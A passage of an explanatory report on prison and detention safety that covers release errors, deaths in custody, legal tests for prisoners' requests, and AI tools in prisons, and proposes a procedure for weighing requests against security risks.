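| Self-inflicted deaths (included in the 360) | 66 | September 2026 |
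| Incidents of self-harm | 68,231 | June 2026 |

All 14 escapees got away from staff escorting them outside prison. Eleven escaped from contractors, who made 589,420 journeys, or about one escape per 54,000 journeys. A curtain or a kitchen job could have contributed only indirectly to these escapes. An unmonitored phone call might matter more, since a prisoner could use it to tell a friend the date of his hospital appointment.

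Self-inflicted deaths outnumbered escapes by nearly five to one. Many of the people who died or hurt themselves had probably not been refused anything important, so the table doesn't measure the harm of refusing requests. It does show that self-harm is a much more common problem in prisons than escape.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, 37 people died in US immigration detention, the most in ICE's history. ICE was holding about 66,000 people a day in July, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* (2026). *Records reveal suicide prevention failures before ICE detainee deaths* (Terpstra, 2026) counted 12 suicides or apparent suicides since the mass deportation campaign began, a longer period than the fiscal year.

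The public mostly learns of escapes from ICE detention through news reports. In June 2025, for example, four men broke through a wall at Delaney Hall in Newark, New Jersey. A handful of such reports isn't enough to calculate an escape rate.

### What the counts miss

A prison usually notices an escape by the next headcount, but the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) counts an escape only if the prisoner stays free for 15 minutes or commits an offence before recapture. The figures therefore leave out a prisoner who gets over the fence and is caught ten minutes later without committing an offence.

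Releases in error are harder to notice, because everyone involved thinks the prisoner was supposed to leave. In November 2025, the government's *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 October 2025* reported 91. The monthly figures in the later *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026* add up to 129 for the same seven months. The 38 additional releases, a 42 percent increase, had already happened but were missing from the first count.

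Prisons record self-harm only when staff see it and write it down, so they miss cuts that a man hides under his sleeve. The prison service's annual digest also doesn't count refused or unanswered requests, so nobody can compare self-harm among people whose requests staff granted with self-harm among people whose requests staff refused.

The lack of escapes from inside prisons may mean that the rules are stricter than they need to be, or it may be a result of those rules. The total doesn't show which, so a governor who wants to know whether a particular rule matters has to relax it somewhere, keep it elsewhere and compare the results.

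### The prisoner who came back to the gate

In the year to March 2026, prisons and their escort services released 192 people by mistake, and nobody broke out of a prison. The most notorious case began at Chelmsford prison on 24 October 2025. Dame Lynne Owens, a former deputy head of London's Metropolitan Police, reconstructed it almost minute by minute in *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (2026).

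Hadush Kebatu, an asylum seeker from Ethiopia, was serving 12 months for sexual offences against a 14-year-old girl and a woman. A van was due to take him to an immigration removal centre that day to await deportation. His file held an order for the transfer and an escort record with "Not For Release" ticked. It also held a release licence, which staff had printed in case the deportation did not go ahead.

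The manager who discharged him focused on the licence and disregarded the deportation papers. The manager also gave him a gate pass marked "Release", so nobody stopped him at the gate.

Kebatu then went back and told a member of staff, who called for help, that someone was supposed to collect him for deportation. Three managers came to talk to him. According to the prison service's investigation, they told him to go to the station and travel to the probation office in Harlow. One of them phoned the prison's cashier for a travel warrant. The cashier objected that Kebatu was meant to go to a removal centre, and the manager reportedly replied, "leave it with me".

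The escort company rang at 11:19 to say its van was on the way, and the prison didn't mention that the prisoner had left. The prison told the police at 12:57, 15 minutes after he had boarded a train to London. The girl he had assaulted learned from social media that he was free. Police arrested him two days after he left the prison, and the government deported him on 28 October. The search cost two police forces about £150,000.

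Staff sent Kebatu away even though he asked them to keep him in custody. Nobody had granted him a concession or become less vigilant because of him. The cashier and the worker at the gate saw that something was wrong, but they were junior and the managers didn't act on it. Owens also found that staff at Chelmsford felt able to question a process but were more hesitant to challenge a colleague's behaviour.

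Software might not have done better. The "Not For Release" marker was on the paper escort record but missing from the digital one, and staff had used the prison's database to prepare the gate pass. An automatic gate that relied on the database would have opened. The best evidence that day was a prisoner's statement, which software handling requests could easily have filed as a question about travel.

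Wandsworth prison in London then released two more men by mistake. PoliticsHome's *David Lammy Says He Made "Right Judgement" Not Telling PMQs* reports that the prison freed Kaddour-Cherif, an Algerian sex offender, in late October. A few days later it freed Billy Smith, who had just been sentenced to 45 months for fraud. Smith handed himself in that Thursday, according to LBC's *AI chatbots could be introduced at HMP Wandsworth after prisoner release blunder*.

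### Lost warrants, shared names and people held too long

Owens examined 35 other mistaken releases and sorted the causes into four overlapping types: staff miscalculated the sentence, missed a document, recorded the wrong outcome in court or released the wrong person.

In one case, a prison received bail papers for a son and released his father. The two men were co-defendants with the same name and case number, and only their dates of birth distinguished them. In another, a judge sentenced a man to 20 weeks in prison, but the court clerk recorded a sentence without custody, and the man walked out of the courthouse. A warrant that could have exposed the mistake went to the wrong prison, which neither acted on it nor forwarded it. He was free for 255 days, and the error was discovered only because he was charged with assault.

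Mistakes in sentence calculations can have worse results. A man convicted of robbery got credit for the same time on remand more than once because staff overlooked an earlier sentence. During the 174 days he should have been in prison, he committed a firearms offence.

These offices are very busy. At Hull prison, one inbox received more than 60 emails from courts in two hours. Staff also had to apply 20 changes of law or policy between March 2023 and November 2025, most of them meant to relieve overcrowding. According to the House of Commons Library's *Prisoners released in error*, the chief inspector of prisons also blamed large caseloads and very inexperienced staff.

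The most useful evidence came from a check that Owens had asked for, in which the ministry looked for mistakes in 386 releases it believed were correct. It found that two people had left early, by two and five days, and that prisons had held 14 people past their release dates, half of them for one day and one for 12 days.

That is seven people held too long for each one released too early. The sample is small, so the true share held too long could be from about 2 to 6 percent, but even the lower figure would affect many people. Holding someone even one extra day is unlawful, but no one declares a critical incident when it happens. The prison service counts mistaken releases every year, but its annual digest doesn't count the people it kept too long.

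The ministry concluded that fewer than 1 percent of all releases were errors. Owens was right to disagree. Two errors in 386 cases means the rate of undetected errors alone could be close to 2 percent. The ministry had also replaced four cases in the original sample because it already knew they were errors, far more than it should have expected to draw.

### From a chatbot to fingerprints

On 10 November 2025 the prisons minister, Lord Timpson, told the House of Lords that an AI team had visited Wandsworth prison to look for quick fixes. The team thought an AI chatbot would help, as would a tool for cross-checking aliases, because some offenders have more than 20. Wandsworth releases about 2,000 people a year and Gartree prison releases an average of two, according to Parallel Parliament's *Accidental Prison Releases Debate* (2025).

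Owens reviewed three AI or data tools that grew out of this work. One is a chatbot that answers staff's questions about sentencing policy. Another is an alias checker that looks for duplicate records, known aliases and misspelled names. The third is a "smart inbox" that reads emails from courts and sends each warrant to the right prison. In its first full week of testing at Wandsworth, it found 15 misdirected warrants a day.

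The evidence is strongest for the inbox, because misdirected warrants had caused actual releases and the test found actual misdirected warrants. Owens was less interested in the chatbot. She wanted the government to simplify sentence calculations before giving staff more advice about them. She called all the tools sticking plasters, since courts and prisons would still be typing the same facts into systems that aren't connected.

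Prisons already had software that calculates release dates. Officials put its accuracy at 99.996 percent, based on reported bugs. That figure leaves out mistakes nobody noticed, as does the count of mistaken releases. The software also relies on what staff type in. If they leave out one of a prisoner's sentences, it will calculate the wrong date even when it is working correctly.

In a letter to MPs that UK Parliament published in April 2026, the Justice Secretary, David Lammy, mentioned £10 million he had already announced for AI tools to prevent releases in error. That month the ministry deployed software that extracts the key details from warrant emails, and built record-linking into the prisoner profiles that staff use. It began testing fingerprint checks in a few prisons in August. A direct digital link between courts and prisons, the closest to what Owens wanted, was still on its list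 of plans for December. At the end of June, Lammy was still telling the Commons, "We have a paper-based system", according to Westminster Brief's *Prisoner Releases in Error*.

Mistaken releases fell from about 18 a month between April and October 2025 to 8–10 a month from December to March. The tools can't have caused much of the fall, because most of it came before their national rollout. Prisons had introduced longer checklists and were under intense scrutiny, and some recent errors may not have been discovered yet.

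All these checks are meant to stop people being released too early, but they could also cause more people to be held too long. An alias checker that wrongly links a man to his cousin's outstanding warrant could keep him in prison past his release date. Now that the tools are in use, the ministry should repeat its sample of 386 with more cases and publish figures for both early and late releases.

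### Deaths after unanswered requests and missed checks

In England and Wales, the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman investigates deaths in custody. The minister appoints the Ombudsman, but the office is independent of the prisons it examines, according to its *Annual Report 2025 to 2026* (2026).

One of its best-known investigations, published in 2021, concerns the death of a newborn baby at Bronzefield women's prison in September 2019. The mother was 18 and on remand. She rang her cell bell twice that evening and asked for a nurse, but no nurse came. Officers looked into the cell twice during the night and noticed nothing wrong. She gave birth alone. The next morning, other prisoners raised the alarm by telling staff about the blood.

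Nobody could establish whether a nurse would have saved the baby. But the request was short, clear and urgent, and the prison had a record of the bell. Software could easily alert a manager when a call for a nurse has gone unanswered for ten minutes. Officers carried out their checks that night, so a system that only confirmed the checks would have reported no problem.

In 2023, the US Department of Justice's Inspector General reported that staff at a New York jail had made concessions to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, and missed checks on him before his death there in August 2019. After an earlier apparent suicide attempt, psychologists had said he needed a cellmate. When the cellmate left, staff didn't assign another. They allowed Epstein an unmonitored phone call on his last evening, and he had more bedding in his cell than he should have. Officers did no rounds or counts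 from about 10:40pm until they found him dead at 6:30 the next morning.

Extra sheets are a trivial comfort for most prisoners. They became dangerous in his case because he was suicidal, alone and unobserved, and no one had considered those facts together. Doing the rounds would have been the most effective remedy. Small permissions and lapses can combine to threaten a prisoner's life as well as the prison's security.

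The records Terpstra reviewed show breakdowns in suicide prevention at several ICE detention centres. Less is known about deaths in psychiatric detention. In Scotland, 261 people died in custody or state care in 2025, and 147 of them were detained on mental health grounds. Most of the 261 deaths get no public investigation, according to the University of Glasgow's *State-involved deaths increase to five people per week in Scotland*.

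Death investigations can establish what a person asked for and what staff did about it, but, like escape inquiries, they can't measure how dangerous a lapse usually is.

### Trials on psychiatric wards

Patients on psychiatric wards told the nursing researcher Len Bowers and his colleagues that they absconded because they were bored, frightened of other patients or worried about home, and locking the door doesn't solve any of those problems.

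Bowers, Alexander and Gaskell (2003), in *A trial of an anti-absconding intervention in acute psychiatric wards*, tested a package of small changes on five wards. Patients signed in and out in a book. Nurses spent time each day with the patients most likely to leave and asked about their worries. They also took care over how they broke bad news, and talked to patients who had come back. Absconding fell by about a quarter.

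The researchers compared the same wards before and after the change, without a separate control group, so something other than the package may have caused the fall. The study also covered ordinary acute wards, and a patient who walks out of one to feed his cat is very different from a prisoner planning an escape with friends outside.

Safewards, a later programme from the same group, had a much stronger test. Bowers, James and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards*, randomly assigned 31 wards at 15 English hospitals to either Safewards or a programme to improve staff health, so that both groups were trying something new. The Safewards wards introduced ten practices, such as regular meetings where patients and staff help each other, and a box of calming items for upset patients.

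On shifts with incidents, Safewards wards had 15 percent fewer conflicts (plausible range 6 to 24 percent), which included violence, self-harm and absconding. Staff also used 26 percent fewer coercive measures and similar responses (range 10 to 34 percent). The researchers call these responses "containment", but they don't mean keeping people inside. The fall in conflict suggests that staff did not reduce restraint simply by ignoring bad behaviour, because that should have increased conflict.

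The trial has critics, including Mustafa (2015), who wrote *The Safewards study lacks rigour despite its randomised design*. Ward staff recorded the incidents themselves, so enthusiastic nurses may have recorded fewer. The trial also lasted only a few months, too short to show whether patients would eventually exploit a friendlier ward. It's still the best experiment on this question, because the researchers chose at random which wards would change.

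Safewards is also only partly a trial of granting requests, because much of it concerns how staff talk to patients, including how they refuse a request without humiliating anyone. A nurse who explains why the garden is closed and offers a walk at four is following the programme as much as one who opens the garden, but a request handler that just sends "Declined" is not following it.

### Visits, temporary release and reoffending

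People who get visits in prison reoffend less. Duwe and Clark (2013), in *Blessed Be the Social Tie That Binds*, followed 16,420 people released from Minnesota prisons. After adjusting for differences such as criminal record, they found that people who had been visited had a 13 percent lower risk of a new felony conviction. Mitchell, Spooner and colleagues (2016) combined 16 studies in *The effect of prison visitation on reentry success* and found 26 percent less reoffending among people who had visits.

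Prisoners don't receive visits at random. A man whose sister visits every month probably also has somewhere to stay when he gets out, and that may be what keeps him out of trouble. Researchers can adjust for his age and criminal record, but prisons don't collect data on whether he has a place to stay.

An invented example shows how far this could mislead. Suppose 30 percent of 500 prisoners with supportive families reoffend, as do 50 percent of another 500 without them. Visits have no effect on reoffending, but 400 of the first group get them and only 100 of the second. Of the 500 prisoners who get visits, 170 will reoffend, compared with 230 of the 500 who don't. That is 26 percent less reoffending, the same as in the real studies, even though the visits had no effect.

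The real effect is probably above zero, since it's hard to keep a family together without seeing them. A prison could measure it by offering free travel to randomly chosen families, or extra phone credit to randomly chosen prisoners. Refusing visits at random would be unethical. The man with the Sunday video call should see his daughter even if it doesn't affect his chances of reoffending.

Temporary release is a much bigger concession than a visit. The prison service recorded 404,005 releases on temporary licence in England and Wales in the year to March 2026. Prisoners broke a condition 925 times, usually in a less serious way than running away, and failed to return by midnight 51 times, or about once in 7,900 releases. In 20 cases, the main reason for the failure was a new offence.

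HMPPS also cites a large 2018 study in which more temporary release, in suitable cases, was associated with slightly less reoffending. The low failure rate for temporary release partly reflects good selection, because staff chose people they trusted, many of whom went out repeatedly to the same job. It doesn't show what would happen if a prison let everyone out, but it does show that staff can allow something that looks very risky hundreds of thousands of times a year, with few serious failures, if they choose people carefully and check that they come back.

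### What former prisoners say about shifting rules

These figures don't show what it's like to ask for something and not understand the answer. In *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*, Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington asked 17 people in the Seattle area about prison tablets, kiosks and messaging. Twelve had been in prison and five were relatives. The team held four focus groups and five interviews, transcribed them by hand and looked for common themes.

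Everyone described heavy censorship, and many found it arbitrary. One man said he and a friend could send the same picture to two people, and staff would deliver one and reject the other. A woman emailed her husband to ask him to call her, and staff told her the message was obscene. An officer stopped another man's wife from sending him photographs of his legal papers because there was "too much text to review".

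Often nobody told the interviewees that staff had blocked a message. One woman never knew whether her email was waiting in the mailroom, whether it had made someone suspicious, or whether the tablet was broken. After her release she was afraid to use social media in case she wasn't allowed to. These interviews suggest why the British prisoners in the kiosk studies valued being able to see that a request had arrived.

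Restrictions could also cause disorder. One man said there weren't enough working kiosks, so prisoners fought over them. He suspected that officers wanted the fights to justify a bigger budget. The interviews are good evidence that he distrusted the officers, but they can't show whether he was right.

Eiger and colleagues recruited people through advocacy groups and then through those people's friends, so the group may have been unusually critical. They did not interview anyone still in prison or any staff. An officer might have known a good reason for blocking one of those pictures. With 17 people from one region, the study can identify problems worth looking for but can't show how common they are.

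Prison staff have similar complaints. Those Owens spoke to found their new release checklist confusing and full of irrelevant questions, and court clerks felt "set up to fail". She was investigating mistaken releases, so her interviews don't show what officers think about granting small requests. A study of that would be valuable, since officers get the blame when a concession goes wrong.

### How a safer policy can still lead to an escape

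The trials suggest that wards get safer when staff are more responsive, while inquiries have found that small concessions helped prisoners escape from Whitemoor and the Maze. These findings can both be true, because the trials measure what usually happens and the inquiries examined rare, serious failures. The people involved also had different reasons for wanting to leave. A bored patient on an acute ward may stop wanting to leave once a nurse listens to him, but that was not what motivated an organised group of IRA prisoners.

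Suppose a prison holds 1,000 people and has 20 serious incidents a year, such as assaults, suicide attempts or escapes. It starts granting more requests, and the number falls to 16 because people are calmer. But five prisoners end up with combinations of permissions that nobody noticed, and each of them now has an extra 20 percent chance of causing a serious incident each year. That adds one incident a year on average, for a total of 17.

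The new policy has prevented four incidents a year and added one, a net reduction of three. If the added incident is an escape, there will be an inquiry, which will correctly find that concessions made the escape possible, but no one will hold an inquiry into the four incidents that were prevented.

But if the escape does as much harm as five ordinary incidents, the total is equivalent to 21 incidents, and the prison was better off being strict. An escape could plausibly do that much harm from a unit for people who would kill someone if they got out, but this is very unlikely at a centre for people who have overstayed their visas.

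The prison could instead find the five combinations and change one permission in each. It would then have 16 incidents a year, and 995 prisoners would keep everything they had been given.

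## Legal tests and a procedure for deciding requests

When a prison finds a dangerous combination of permissions, the law may prevent it from withdrawing whichever one is easiest. In the United States, religious practice and disability get the strongest protection. For most other requests, courts leave the decision largely to staff, who therefore need a good way to make it.

### Turner v. Safley and the reasonable rule

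In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner v. Safley* (1987), prisoners challenged two Missouri rules. One generally stopped prisoners from writing to prisoners at other prisons unless the two were close relatives or the letter concerned legal matters. The other let prisoners marry only for "compelling reasons", which in practice meant a pregnancy or the birth of a child. The Court upheld the rule on letters and struck down the rule on marriage.

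It held that a prison rule may limit a constitutional right if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim of the prison. Judges consider four factors:

- whether there is a rational connection between the rule and a legitimate, neutral aim
- whether prisoners have other ways to exercise the right
- how allowing it would affect guards, other prisoners and the prison's resources
- whether there is an obvious, easy alternative that would cost the prison almost nothing

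Officials testified that prisoners could use letters to each other to plan escapes and assaults, and that Missouri was trying to keep gang members apart. Prisoners could still write to people outside. The prisoners suggested that staff could read the letters instead of banning them, but officials said staff couldn't read them all and that prisoners could write in code.

The case for the marriage rule was much weaker. Officials feared violence over "love triangles", but the Court pointed out that rivalries develop without a wedding. Federal prisons already let prisoners marry unless the warden found a threat to security or public safety, so there was an easy alternative.

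AI weakens part of the case for banning letters, because software can now read all of them. A prisoner could argue that monitoring has become an easy alternative to a ban. The prison could reply that coded messages still get past the software and that staff would have to check letters flagged by mistake. If the prisoner won, he could send letters, but software would read them all.

The man who wants to take his Sunday video call in the interview room would probably lose under this test, because he can still call from the dayroom and staff have a rational reason to want him where an officer can see him. A refusal can be lawful even when it is a poor decision.

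### The half-inch beard

Congress set a much stricter test for religion. Under the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000 (RLUIPA), a prisoner must first show that a rule substantially burdens a sincere religious practice. The state or local prison must then prove that the burden is the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest. The Act may also require the prison to spend money.

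Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas, believed he shouldn't trim his beard at all, but offered to keep it to half an inch. The prison refused, arguing that he could hide contraband in the beard, or shave it off to disguise himself and escape. In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Holt.

The Court agreed that stopping contraband and identifying prisoners were compelling aims. But Arkansas already searched prisoners' hair and clothing, so it could also search a short beard or make Holt run a comb through it. It could photograph him with and without the beard. The prison replied that a prisoner working in the fields could shave, swap identity cards with someone and enter a restricted area. The Court pointed out that the prison already allowed moustaches, and quarter-inch beards for prisoners with skin conditions, which prisoners could also shave off.

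Arkansas also argued that many more prisoners might ask for religious beards than for medical ones. The Court dismissed this as the "classic rejoinder of bureaucrats", who refuse one exception because they would have to make it for everybody. Small risks add up, so the argument has slightly more force than the Court allowed. But Arkansas had no evidence that many beards together would be dangerous, and most states and the federal government already permitted them.

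The prison also has to justify its refusal for the particular prisoner. Judges can take a capability leak into account, though they could miss one if they look at each request alone. If a prison showed that a man's job and evening pass would make a private prayer room dangerous, it would have the specific evidence that Arkansas lacked. The prison can also question whether a belief is sincere, and may be able to withdraw an accommodation that someone abuses.

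Courts may believe security claims too readily. In Holt's case, a magistrate judge said it was "almost preposterous to think" he could hide contraband in his beard, but still recommended dismissing the case out of deference to the prison. Two higher courts agreed. The best reply to this concern is that the Supreme Court overruled them and said that respecting officials' expertise doesn't mean accepting whatever they say. Justice Sotomayor added that officials deserve deference when they give a plausible explanation and support it with the evidence reasonably available.

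That reply is only partly convincing, because the Supreme Court hears few cases and the stricter test covers only religion. AI may also make the problem worse, since a language model can write a plausible security reason for any refusal in seconds. Judges should give little weight to a well-written reason unless staff can point to the evidence behind it.

### Disability and civil detention

Ronald Yeskey, a prisoner in Pennsylvania, could have earned parole in six months at a boot camp, but the state refused him a place because he had high blood pressure. In 1998 the Supreme Court held in his case that the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state prisons.

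The Act's regulations require a prison to make reasonable changes to its rules for a disabled person unless the changes would fundamentally alter what it provides. The prison can refuse someone who poses a direct threat to others, but it must first assess that person individually, considering how severe and how likely the harm is and whether a change in procedure would reduce it. Federal agencies, including ICE, have similar duties under the Rehabilitation Act. Some courts still defer heavily to prisons in disability cases.

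Suppose the man with the Sunday call writes that he can't hear his daughter over the television. If he is partly deaf, the law may entitle him to use the interview room. A request handler that files his message under "comfort" could cause the centre to break the law, even though he never mentioned a disability. Staff should ask about his hearing before they decide.

He is also not being punished. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), a case about people awaiting trial, the Supreme Court said that judges may infer punishment when a restriction isn't reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. Courts apply similar reasoning to immigration detainees. The federal appeals court for the western states goes further. It presumes that civil detainees' conditions are punitive if they are as harsh as those of people held on criminal charges, and the detention centre then has to justify them.

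A detention centre therefore can't refuse a man a private call on the grounds that he deserves harsher conditions. It can refuse for reasons of safety or order, or to make sure he attends his hearings, and courts take those reasons seriously. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles jail's ban on contact visits for people who hadn't been convicted.

### When a right has no remedy

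Damon Landor, a Rastafarian, had let his hair grow for about two decades because of a religious vow. With three weeks left in a short sentence, Louisiana moved him to a third facility. He says that he handed the intake guard a copy of a court ruling that protected Rastafarians' hair, and that the guard threw it in the trash. Guards then handcuffed him to a chair and shaved his head.

Landor sued for damages. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety*. Congress had attached RLUIPA's conditions to federal money for state prisons. The majority held that Congress couldn't make individual officers pay damages under those conditions unless the officers had knowingly agreed to that. The Court had already ruled in 2011 that the Act doesn't allow damages against the states. It left open whether the Act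 allows damages against anyone.

Officers still have to obey the Act, and a court can order a prison to stop breaking it. But Landor had left prison by the time he sued, so an order couldn't help him. Justice Jackson, dissenting, wrote that prisoners will often have no remedy. They must use the prison's own complaints process before suing, and a state can end a prisoner's request for a court order by moving them. The first decision and a fast appeal inside the prison therefore matter more.

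Federal custody comes under a related law, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which has the same strict test but does allow damages against federal officials personally. An ICE officer who shaved a detainee's head could therefore face a damages claim that Louisiana's guards can't. It is less clear how far this applies to guards who work for private contractors.

Those contractors sometimes argue that they aren't liable because they were following the government's directions. Under another 2026 ruling, if a judge rejects this defence before trial, the contractor must wait until the case ends to appeal (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, 2026). Mann (2026), in *Court rejects ICE contractor’s right to immediate appeal*, expects the decision to help people who sue over other detention centres. If a contractor's chatbot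 mishandled a plea for a doctor, blaming ICE's standards would be a weak defence, because the standards permit such tools but don't require them.

### The least restrictive option outside America

The UN General Assembly adopted the Nelson Mandela Rules in 2015 as minimum standards for treating prisoners. They aren't binding, though inspectors and courts often refer to them. Under the rules, prisons should impose no more restriction than safe custody and good order require. Staff should answer requests promptly, and if they reject a request or delay it unduly, the prisoner should be able to take it to a judge or another authority. Only health professionals may make clinical decisions, and other staff may not overrule them. A prison that used a security score to decide whether a prisoner sees a nurse would break that rule.

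Under the European Prison Rules, restrictions must be the minimum necessary and proportionate to their purpose. Prisoners should get reasons for a refusal and be able to appeal to an independent authority. These rules aren't binding either, but they set a stricter standard than *Turner*, because staff must look for a milder measure before refusing a request.

Under the code of practice for the Mental Health Act, staff in English psychiatric hospitals should choose the least restrictive option that is safe. They should also avoid blanket restrictions, which apply to a whole ward without anyone assessing the individual patients. The Mental Health Act 2025 requires the code to include least restriction among its principles. The House of Lords decided in 2005, in a case about seclusion at Ashworth, that a hospital may depart from the code if it has cogent reasons. So if one patient hides a blade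 behind his curtain, the hospital can remove that curtain, but it would need a much better reason to remove everyone's.

### Rules for the software

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024), on AI in prisons and probation, advises member states, including the United Kingdom, to use AI only when strictly necessary and in the way that harms human rights least. Professionals should make the decisions that follow from a risk assessment, which "should not be automated". If an AI-based decision affects someone's rights, they should be able to get a human review and make an effective complaint. AI may help arrange appointments but shouldn't replace face-to-face contact with staff, families or doctors.

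A prison that let software refuse private calls based on a violence score would go against this recommendation. But it isn't binding, so a prisoner in England couldn't win a case just by citing it.

The EU's AI Act is binding, though its main rules for custody don't apply yet. Its bans on the most harmful uses of AI began to apply in February 2025. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as human oversight and reliable data, were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in law enforcement. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

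The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give a prison tool that predicts reoffending as an example of a high-risk system. They place case-management software outside the law-enforcement category, along with video software that detects a fighting stance without identifying anyone. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that having a person involved doesn't change a system's classification.

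A request handler bought as case-management software might fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a sorting mistake could keep a sick man from seeing a nurse. A violence predictor would have to meet those rules even if it only advised staff. The Commission should address request handlers explicitly in the final guidelines.

### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal that draws on these laws and on the evidence about escapes, deaths and software. No law requires it in this form, and it would need testing before any institution relied on it.

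Staff would first ask whether someone could come to harm while waiting. Any message about health or safety goes to a staff member at once, and no risk score can delay it. Software may move a message up the queue but never down. Because language models miss some emergencies, people in custody also need a button or bell that reaches staff directly.

A prisoner could fake chest pain to get a trip to hospital, and recent escapes in England and Wales have happened during escorted journeys. But a nurse can examine him without taking him anywhere. If he needs hospital, his record may affect how many officers go with him, but not whether he goes.

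Staff also shouldn't do anything irreversible while a serious objection is unanswered. The guards at Landor's prison could have waited an hour for a lawyer to read the ruling he was carrying.

Next, staff check whether the law gives the request special protection, as it may with religion, disability or contact with a lawyer. If so, they look for a way to grant the request and refuse only if they can show that no milder measure would work.

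Staff judge all other requests on their benefit, the check they would remove and the permissions already in force. To assess the benefit, they ask the person and anyone who knows him well. They must describe the loss of a check specifically enough for a colleague to fix it, so "no officer can see the interview room on Sundays" is useful, but "security" is too vague. The inquiry into the 1983 Maze escape found that new concessions weakened security mainly when the prison didn't increase its precautions to match. If a request removes no check and doesn't combine dangerously with existing permissions, staff should grant it without asking the person to prove that he needs it.

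They then choose one of five answers:

- Grant the request as asked, if any risk is too small to justify conditions.
- Grant it in altered form, if a change would replace the lost check and keep most of the benefit.
- Grant it with an end date, if it is safe now but depends on something that may change, such as staffing.
- Refer it, if somebody else may know something that would change the answer.
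- Refuse it, with reasons and a right of appeal, if none of the other answers is safe enough.

Software could look up existing permissions and suggest an answer. It could also grant some routine requests by itself, such as a change of library slot, once the institution has tested it on them. A person would make every decision to refuse a request or relax a security rule.

### The Sunday call in numbers

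Suppose the man wants to make a private call from the interview room on each of the next 50 Sundays. The numbers here are invented. A private call is worth one point more to him than a call in the dayroom. Each private call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a serious breach of containment. After 25 calls, the centre moves the officer who watches the corridor, and the chance rises to 5 in 10,000 per call. The total risk over the 50 calls is 25 × 0.0001 + 25 × 0.0005, or 1.5 percent.

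In the altered version of the call, the screen faces a blank wall and an officer occasionally looks through the window. The man loses a tenth of the benefit, the risk falls by 80 percent, and the officer's time counts as a loss of 0.1 points per call.

If the permission has an end date, he gets the room for 25 Sundays on the terms he requested. A review then takes one point of staff time. The reviewer notices that the corridor officer has gone and renews the permission in the altered form.

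The last three columns show the benefit minus staff time and expected harm. A harm of 1,000 points means a breach would be as bad as losing 1,000 private calls.

| Answer | Benefit | Staff time | Chance of breach | Net result if harm is 1,000 | Net result if harm is 10,000 | Net result if harm is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant as asked | 50 | 0 | 1.5% | 35 | −100 | −1,450 |
| Altered form | 45 | 5 | 0.3% | 37 | 10 | −260 |
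| End date | 47.5 | 3.5 | 0.5% | 39 | −6 | −456 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first harm estimate might suit a man with no record of violence, for whom setting an end date is the best option. If a breach would be ten times worse, only the altered form, with the blank wall and the glance through the window, is better than refusing. For someone who might have a witness killed, the harm could be 100,000 points, and refusal is best. An equally burdensome check that removed 98 percent of the risk would make granting even that request better than refusing, with a net result of 10, but the centre would need good evidence that the check was that effective.

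If the harm were only 100 points, staff should grant the request as asked, for a net result of 48.5, because the alterations would lower that result.

Referral is useful when staff don't know which column applies. Suppose the man's file mentions a gang, so there is a 90 percent chance that the harm is 1,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 100,000. The expected harm is 10,900, and the best answer without more information is the altered form, worth about 7 points. If the security office can find out which figure is right in two weeks, using 3 points of staff time, the expected result rises to about 30, even though the man loses two private calls. If the office is unlikely to learn anything, referral only delays the decision.

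Other permissions would change the risk too. If the man could also bring a tablet that makes calls, the room would have a second camera besides the one on the wall screen. Staff could keep the rest of the arrangement and ask him to leave the tablet outside.

Anyone who answers the request is already comparing a father's talk with his daughter to a stranger's safety, though some people will object that nobody can measure the two on the same scale. A rough comparison is often enough. Granting the call as asked is better than refusing it as long as a breach would be less bad than losing about 3,300 private calls. With the low-effort check, the limit rises to about 13,300 calls. Staff who are confident that the harm of a breach is well below both figures don't need to agree on an exact number.

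The reply answers only part of the objection. The man gets the benefit while a witness or an officer may bear the risk, and a single total doesn't show this. Staff also choose the numbers, and since people will blame them for a breach, they may undervalue the call. People who have been in custody should help to set the values, though they and the staff may never agree. For these reasons, the procedure deals with urgent care and legal rights before anyone counts points.

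### A running record of permissions

Staff need a shared record to know which permissions are in force. Each entry would contain the permission, the reason for it, who granted it, the check it removed, what replaced that check, and the date when somebody must review it. Whenever someone added a permission or changed the rooms or staffing, software would search the record for a short list of forbidden outcomes, such as unobserved contact with an unapproved outsider.

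The record can also protect the person in custody. Two Louisiana facilities respected Landor's vow before a third shaved his head. The warden there demanded proof of his beliefs, which would have been harder to justify if a record of the accommodation had been transferred with him.

But a record like this could also become a pretext for refusing everything. Someone with twenty permissions has more than a thousand combinations of three, and an officer who wants to say no could make one of them sound sinister. To prevent this, staff should have to name the permissions involved and the forbidden outcome they would produce, and that outcome should already be on the list. They should then change whichever permission matters least to the person. Managers should also compare refusal rates between wings, since a sudden rise on one may mean officers there are using the record as an excuse.

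The record could also lead to more surveillance. It should therefore contain only permissions, not what people say on the phone or where they walk. Staff shouldn't feed it into a risk score, because someone with many medical needs would then look dangerous. Each person should be able to read and correct his own entries, and the institution should delete them when it no longer needs them. The Council of Europe likewise advises prisons to collect only the data they need for a specific task and to use it only for that task.

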